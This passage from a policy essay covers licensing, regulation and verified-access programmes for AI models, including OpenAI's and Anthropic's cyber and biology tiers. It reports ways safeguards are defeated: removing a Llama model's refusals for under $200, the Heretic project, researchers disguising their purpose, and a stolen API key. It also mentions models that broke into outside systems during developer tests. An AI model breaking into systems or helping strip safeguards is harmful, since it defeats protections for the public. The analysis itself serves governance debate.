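Carelessness probably explains a lot of this, because people neglect even very light duties. A second audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), examined models labelled with permissive licences. These allow almost any use, so people have little reason to hide their purpose, but they require people to pass on the licence text and copyright notice. The licence text was missing from 95.8% of the models. Even when a model had the proper notices, only 5.75% of the applications using it kept them.

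Honest users can struggle to find out what a model's licence terms are. In a 2026 Hugging Face discussion, *Is the license: mit on these weights intentional?*, a developer building a music service asked about a model that separates a song into its instruments. The model's author had written in 2022 and 2023 that the weights were for research, because of the terms on the training data, but a new copy had an MIT label, which allows commercial use. The developer offered to switch models if the label was a mistake.

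### Llama in Chinese military research

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue and wrote that it was meant for gathering intelligence and helping with operational decisions. Reuters couldn't confirm how capable it was, and nothing in the researchers' paper proved that soldiers were using it.

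Meta said that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy. The policy clearly banned military use, but Meta had no way to enforce the ban. ConductAtlas explains that a breach allows Meta to end the Llama licence and require the user to delete every copy, but Meta can't inspect a Chinese military laboratory to check that it has done so. The public learned about ChatBIT only because its makers published a paper.

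Within days Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Whether a military task was allowed now depended on which country's forces were doing it. Meta may have had good political reasons, but the change could only help people who had been obeying the ban.

### Enforcement without lawsuits

No court appears to have enforced a limit on use in an AI model's licence. In a precedent from ordinary software, a US appeals court held in 2008 that a company could infringe Robert Jacobsen's copyright in his free model-railway software by ignoring the conditions of its open-source licence. But computers produce a model's weights automatically during training, and it is unsettled whether anyone owns copyright in them. If nobody does, the licence works only as a contract, which generally binds only people who accepted it, and someone who downloaded LLaMA from a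 torrent may not have done so.

Developers and websites sometimes enforce licences without going to court. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed a model related to China's leader, Xi Jinping, citing a clause in the underlying licence. More recently, Meta sent a legal notice to Heretic, a project that removes models' trained refusals. According to Techyon's *heretic has been served a legal notice by meta inc*, the project then took down its modified versions of Llama. Such notices work against people who publish files under a known name, but not against someone running a copy at home.

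A user can also escape the licence through distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's answers. Moming Duan, who drafts AI licences, wrote one that would have extended its conditions to distilled models. He withdrew the draft, partly because there is no reliable way to verify that distillation has happened (Duan 2025, *Output derivatives clause*).

McDuff and colleagues, who support licences that forbid certain uses, admit that tools for tracking compliance are "severely lacking". They suggest a public forum where people could report violations. This might expose a company whose product obviously discriminates, but it would do little against a private user because, as with drones and property photographs, people would report only the violations they can see.

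### When earning money costs a publisher its exemption

The EU AI Act also has a purpose rule for open-weight models, but it applies to the publisher instead of the user. Article 53(2) covers developers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information about its use. It exempts them from the duties to prepare technical documentation and to inform companies that build on the model, but not from the duties on copyright and training data.

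Under Recital 103, the exemption doesn't cover components that somebody sells or otherwise makes money from. The Commission explained in guidelines of July 2025 how it interprets this for models. The guidelines aren't binding, but developers have good reason to follow them because the Commission enforces these duties.

To qualify for the exemption, the licence must let anyone use, modify and share the model without paying. A research-only or non-commercial licence, such as ResearchRAIL, doesn't qualify, and neither does one that limits the number of users, such as Llama's. The publisher may require credit and may include proportionate restrictions on uses that seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights, so a carefully written OpenRAIL licence could qualify.

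A publisher also loses the exemption by charging for the model indirectly, for instance by making users buy support they need to run it, or by collecting their personal data as a condition of access. Optional services don't count if the free model works without them. The Act also disregards transactions between very small businesses.

Suppose four publishers release the same general-purpose model, trained with 10²⁴ operations.

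| Publisher | Exempt from the two documentation duties? |
|---|---|
| A university that gives the model away under Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| A start-up that does the same and sells optional training courses | Yes |
| A start-up that lets academics use it for free but charges businesses | No |
| A university that allows only non-commercial research | No |

The model is equally capable in all four cases. Surprisingly, the university in the last row, which earns nothing and is trying to keep its model within research, has more paperwork than a start-up that lets everyone use the model for anything. The Commission's reading makes sense if the aim is to encourage sharing, but the exemption doesn't correspond to risk.

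The publisher's purpose is fairly easy to prove. An official can read the licence and the price list, which the publisher has to show its customers. This is much easier than finding out why thousands of strangers are running the model. A change of purpose is also visible, because a publisher that starts charging has to announce the price. However, people who downloaded the model earlier will usually keep their free copies.

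The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has the full set of duties, even if it gives the model away and earns nothing from it. Muse Spark Open uses about 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters for each fragment of text. By the usual rule of thumb, it would pass the threshold if Meta had trained it on more than about 40 trillion fragments.

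Some of those duties are a poor fit for open-weight models. Protecting the weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them, and a developer can't report serious incidents it never hears about. The assessment before release matters more than it would for a hosted model, because the developer has few ways to reduce a risk it discovers later.

### Two conclusions from the same fact

Supporters and opponents of controls on models agree that nobody can recall published weights, but they draw opposite conclusions from this.

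Jeremy Howard thinks governments should regulate the use of AI, and he also opposes making toolmakers liable for misuse. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he points out that a model is a collection of numbers that people can copy for almost nothing, and that it does no harm until somebody uses it. He would set rules for high-risk fields, require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protect the infrastructure itself. For example, if a desktop DNA printer could help somebody make a dangerous virus, he would rather secure the printers than restrict all the world's computers.

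He also believes that controls on release would concentrate power. Employees of a few companies would have the full model, while everyone else used a limited version through a website. Rich organisations could train their own for about $100 million, by his 2023 estimate, and criminals could try bribery or theft. The LLaMA leak supports part of this argument, since Meta's approval process failed within a week.

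The senators who wrote to Meta drew the other conclusion, arguing that a company can update a hosted model when people abuse it, but LLaMA would "always be available to bad actors". They therefore asked what Meta had checked before the release. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, go further, discussing a system in which developers would need government approval to train a powerful model, publish its weights or offer access to it. They compare this with the approval of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants strict limits on advanced AI.

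The disagreement is partly about which harms matter most. A regulator can act on a hospital's use of an unsafe diagnostic tool, even if the model came from a torrent, because the hospital has a building, staff and a licence it could lose. Somebody making a biological virus still needs materials and equipment, so suppliers may notice. A cyberattack may need only a computer, so a check before release may be the last chance to prevent the model from being used in one, although the target can still improve its own defences.

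Several of the incidents of 2026 also count against Howard's claim that developing a model can't be harmful. In these, models broke into outside systems during their developers' own tests, before any public release. Howard could reply that testing is a kind of use, but then someone would have to regulate what happens inside the laboratory.

A check before release has to cover what the model could do after somebody removes its trained refusals and gives it better tools, and the developer can only estimate that. Blocking a release also doesn't stop similar models from being released in other countries. IntuitionLabs counts at least eight major suppliers of open-weight models, including the Chinese companies Alibaba and Zhipu, and an American agency could not stop either company from publishing in China.

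Officials can't undo the release of a dangerous open-weight model, whereas if they wrongly hold back a safe one, they can release it a few months later, with some harm to research and competition. This is a good reason to be cautious with the most capable models, but not to hold up a small model that adds little to what people can already download.

Some developers already make this judgement themselves. Meta reports that it tested Muse Spark Open for the most severe risks and that the model met the company's internal thresholds for release. It is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Meta may have made that decision as much for money as for safety, and a company that sets its own thresholds can also change them.

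### Is publishing weights free speech?

In the United States, a law that stopped people from publishing weights would probably face a free speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which prevent publication instead of punishing it afterwards.

The objection comes largely from lawsuits over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed a licence to publish it. He argued that the program's source code, the version that people write and read, was a way of communicating ideas to other scientists. A district court agreed in 1996, and so did an appeals panel in 1999. The panel's decision isn't binding precedent because the appeals court withdrew it in order to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules.

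Two other appeals courts treated code as speech but considered what the code does. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider its practical function when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, reasoning that the program was partly speech but that the government could still regulate its ability to unlock a disc.

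Mark and Scher think model weights are probably not protected speech. Engineers read and discuss the code that trains a model, so that code resembles Bernstein's, but they don't explain ideas to each other with the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Weights are instructions to a machine, much like object code (the form of a program that a computer runs directly), which the *Bernstein* panel's reasoning did not protect.

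An opponent could reply that a language model's function is to produce language, so its function is harder to separate from expression than that of the program in *Corley*. Researchers also publish weights so that others can examine them and repeat experiments, which is closer to scientific communication than Mark and Scher acknowledge. No American court appears to have decided the question.

Even if weights count as speech, Mark and Scher expect courts to accept an approval system with proper procedures. The Supreme Court required such procedures for film censorship in 1965. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to justify a ban and get a prompt ruling. An AI agency might struggle to decide quickly, because testing a powerful model takes time. Mark and Scher also worry that administrative procedures may be too slow for AI.

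A rule on use mostly avoids the problem of censorship because it leaves people free to publish models. For example, a hospital can't easily claim that a requirement to test its diagnostic software is censorship.

Courts could still take purpose into account. Bernstein's program was an academic project, and Mark and Scher think the setting in which somebody develops a model may affect how much protection it gets. They nonetheless advise lawmakers against exempting universities to make a law easier to defend, because a university could also release a dangerous model. They want powerful models from both academia and industry to require approval.

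## Access to restricted capabilities for verified users

A company that hosts its own model can refuse a request from one customer and answer the same request from another. This is useful when honest and dishonest people need the same help. A bank may pay a penetration tester to break into its systems and report the weak points, and the tester needs much the same attack code as a thief.

OpenAI and Anthropic block requests based on what the answers would enable someone to do, then lift some of the blocks for customers who show who they are and what they will use the model for. This is a capability rule with exceptions based partly on purpose, similar to the FCC's experimental licences or a registered laboratory's access to select agents.

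OpenAI and Anthropic both give verified users access to restricted capabilities in cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who could provide more proof, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos model for defensive work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program takes applications from both individuals and organisations.

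### Anthropic's cybersecurity programme

An ordinary customer can use Claude to review code, fix known flaws and sort security alerts. But Claude may refuse to confirm that an attack on a flaw works, or to help with a penetration test that the system's owner has authorised. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access that allow more of this work.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Main evidence, besides identity | Target for a decision |
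|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | A description of the work | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing attack code | Organisations, for up to 75 users | A testing team's experience or accreditation | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks the Red Team tier blocks | None |

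Individuals show a passport or similar document and may have to take a selfie. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation can get Red Team Access only if it is at least a year old, describes its services publicly, employs at least two testers with recognised certificates, and supplies a contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

Most of this evidence shows competence. A certificate in breaking into computers shows that somebody can do it, not that they will do it lawfully. The target's consent would be better evidence of purpose, because a penetration test is legitimate only if the system's owner has agreed to it, usually in writing. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it doesn't appear to check each approval.

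Anthropic reviews the applications itself, with help from the US government for Specialized Access. It normally requires approved customers to let it retain their data so it can monitor for misuse, and its staff review what automated systems flag. Some organisations are already exempt from data retention and can keep that exemption for internal work, which leaves Anthropic with less data to examine if something goes wrong.

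Extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that flood a system until it stops working remain forbidden in every tier. In September Anthropic (2026) told a member of the programme that ransomware development also stays blocked and members could report wrongful blocks through a form. The company can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can also remove a firm that uses its access to serve customers without separate approval. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

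### Biology programmes

OpenAI has two programmes for biologists. One gives them broader use of its general models, and the other gives them access to GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life science research.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms for access to biology capabilities that its ordinary safeguards restrict because somebody could misuse them. The page doesn't list the blocked requests. Only organisations can apply. The person who fills in the form must prove their identity, their position and their authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. This last condition makes it harder to invent a false purpose. A vaccine institute that wants help with a vaccine is credible, but a property company making the same request would have to explain why it needs that help.

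OpenAI decides who qualifies. An approved organisation must name somebody to watch for misuse by its own staff, and must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. It must also report changes to anything in its application. This rule covers a change of purpose but relies on the customer to report it. The published terms don't specify what OpenAI records. A false statement is a material breach of contract, and OpenAI can suspend access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary.

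OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers for the specialised models. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. The Research tier is for frontier biology and includes a newer model. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly, presumably because it has vetted the organisations in the Research tier more thoroughly, but those organisations also have the model that could do more damage.

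When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it redirected almost all biology questions to Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company's tests had shown Fable 5 could give malicious users abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. In August, Anthropic loosened the filter for everyday health and educational questions, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Scientists who need more access have to join the Life Sciences Verification Program, which was still invite-only in early September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

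### Missing figures

Neither company appears to have published how many people have applied, how many it approved, how many legitimate applicants it turned away, or how many approved users it caught misusing their access. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the checks are too strict or too lax.

The few available figures are narrow in scope. Anthropic reports that its August update cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%, but not what share of requests was sent there before the update. An 85% cut could mean a fall from 40% to 6% or from 2% to 0.3%, and a biologist would find the first filter far more annoying. OpenAI admits that a technical error in its verification process led it to remove access from some individual members of Daybreak, but does not say how many.

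Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Only one, a distillation case, involved Fable or Mythos models. This is mildly encouraging, but the report describes only notable cases that Anthropic detected, and these models were available for only part of the period. The offenders used Opus and Sonnet models, some of which Anthropic's verification programme covered at the time, so the finding doesn't rule out misuse by approved users.

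### Researchers without an institution

Independent researchers can get only the lowest cybersecurity tier at either company. OpenAI lets individuals apply for Daybreak Blue but not for the higher tier, Daybreak Red. Blue doesn't loosen the safeguards on the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so independent researchers must use an older model for work those safeguards block.

Individual applicants also have to pass a government ID check, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports. They must be at least 18 and have a paid plan and a physical security key for signing in. If OpenAI rejects them, its support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it.

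OpenAI judges applicants partly by their ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. This may be a sensible way to distribute a scarce tool, but it has little to do with whether an applicant is dangerous, and it probably favours well-known firms. A hobbyist who studies software flaws gets less access than a professional does, even though drone rules place lighter duties on hobbyists than on professionals.

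Access is harder for biologists to get, because neither of OpenAI's biology programmes accepts individuals. The 18-year-old who did cancer research at home in Irvine could apply for Daybreak Blue, but not for either biology programme.

Approval can be quick for someone with a public record. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Anthropic approved one researcher about three hours after its safeguards blocked them. The newsletter suggests that Anthropic looks for published work tied to an organisation. This is a single case, and a researcher who works anonymously would have much less to show.

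Even scientists who accept the weaker model can end up with results that are hard to reproduce. If a biologist sends Fable 1,000 questions and the filter diverts 200 of them to the weaker model, her results come from two models. IntuitionLabs recommends recording every switch so that others can repeat the work.

### Users outside the United States

In the summer of 2026 the US government lifered its export ban on Anthropic's two best models, but Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations, according to ERP Today's *life sciences AI*. GPT-Rosalind was also open at first only to American companies and institutions, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *OpenAI’s GPT-Rosalind*. OpenAI has since added a plan for academic laboratories, but only at US universities. A laboratory elsewhere needs a business agreement with OpenAI before it can apply. Daybreak is also unavailable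 in some regions.

Anthropic's Specialized Access could also be awkward for foreign organisations. A Polish grid operator that wanted to test its own defences would have to explain, in a review involving the US government, which attacks it couldn't simulate in the lower tier. Some governments may not want their power companies to disclose that.

### The companies' replies

Anthropic acknowledges that its first biology filter blocked many harmless questions, but says the alternative was to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months, and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It has offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world, but these don't lift the biology restrictions. It is working with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos, and had enrolled the first participants by August.

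OpenAI conceded in its earlier *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers", and described its approach as deliberately conservative where research could also cause harm.

These are good reasons for a cautious filter, especially a temporary one, but weaker reasons for keeping an individual with an excellent record out of the higher tiers. An organisation can supervise its staff and is easier to sue than an individual, but institutional supervision has failed before. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, worked in an army laboratory.

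### False applicants and stolen keys

A criminal who passes the checks gains access to a model that will help with attacks it would otherwise refuse to discuss. The usual penalty is losing the account. Losing a $200 subscription won't deter an extortionist who expects to make $50,000 from one attack, even if he is certain the company will catch him. So the company has to keep him out or stop him before he does any damage.

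Organisations have more to lose by lying. The answers on OpenAI's cybersecurity application form become part of the contract, so a false answer could lead to a lawsuit. That risk should deter an established firm, but not a shell company with no assets.

Even someone with genuine credentials may be a criminal. One extortionist in Anthropic's misuse report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting software flaws to two of the companies he had broken into. Anthropic invites people who earn such rewards to apply for Defense Access, and that invitation would cover him if his claim is true.

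A criminal can also steal an approved customer's access instead of applying. In another case from the report, an attacker used a stolen API key, a code that lets software connect to a model, for roughly three weeks. Anthropic now requires members who use such keys to replace them at least every seven days, which would have cut off that attacker about two weeks earlier. From 15 December 2026, it will no longer allow long-lived keys even in the lowest tier.

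Monitoring can also catch people an identity check misses, because a series of requests reveals more than any single one. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had cut off researchers whose biology work might have helped develop a weapon. One had used an automatically generated account and connected through American servers from a region where Claude isn't available, according to *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* in Tom's Guide. Researchers had also disguised the purpose of their work to get past the safeguards.

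Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic still couldn't determine whether the research was legitimate. The monitoring showed that people were hiding something, but not what they intended to do. Ending their access was reasonable given the possible harm. But an honest vaccine researcher in an unsupported country, with no lawful way to use the model, might have left similar traces.

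### A proposal for general tiers

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) argue that regulators should take over decisions like these. They propose three tiers for all AI systems, named for how people would use the systems.

1. AI for Learning covers systems with deliberately limited abilities. Anyone could use them anonymously and download the weights.
2. AI for Exploration is for research and development. As capability rises, users would have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring.
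3. Full-Scale Frontier AI is for vetted organisations with a legitimate need. The provider would log all use and could revoke access, and nobody could download the weights.

An independent public body, such as a national AI safety institute, would rate each system from 1 to 3 on capability, autonomy, the stakes in its field, and a combination of declared use and demonstrated safety. The highest rating determines the tier. A school tutor built on a frontier model might score 1 for its declared use but 3 for capability, which would put it in tier 3. Toh and Jain write that "purpose cannot lower the tier that capability demands". Purpose can still raise the tier, so even a weak system offered for running a power grid would go into tier 3.

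Autonomy can raise the tier too. An agent that acts for long periods without supervision, as MJ Rathbun did, would move towards tier 3 even if its operator ran it as a hobby.

Despite their names, the tiers rest mainly on capability. The provider declares the use, much as it declares the intended purpose under the EU AI Act, so the declaration doesn't reveal why a particular person wants access. In the upper two tiers, access depends mostly on identity and on having someone to hold accountable. Purpose does matter in tier 3, where organisations must show a legitimate need, but the proposal doesn't specify how officials would check it. It includes little about competence, which Anthropic examines closely before letting anyone write attack code.

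The formulas also need more work. A single indicator combines the declared use with demonstrated safety, although a riskier use should restrict access and better safety should widen it. Toh and Jain also don't give numerical boundaries between the tiers, so two regulators could rate the same model differently.

Putting a public body in charge could still be an improvement. A legislature could require it to publish its approval rates, give reasons for refusals and hear appeals, none of which OpenAI or Anthropic has to do now. But it would be slower than the companies, which already struggle to process applications on time.

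None of these checks works for a model whose weights are public, because nobody has to apply to use it. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for less than $200. Toh and Jain accept that some weights will leak and that some developers will publish theirs. Someone Anthropic rejects can therefore download an open-weight model and remove its refusals, though that model will probably be less capable than the one they applied to use.
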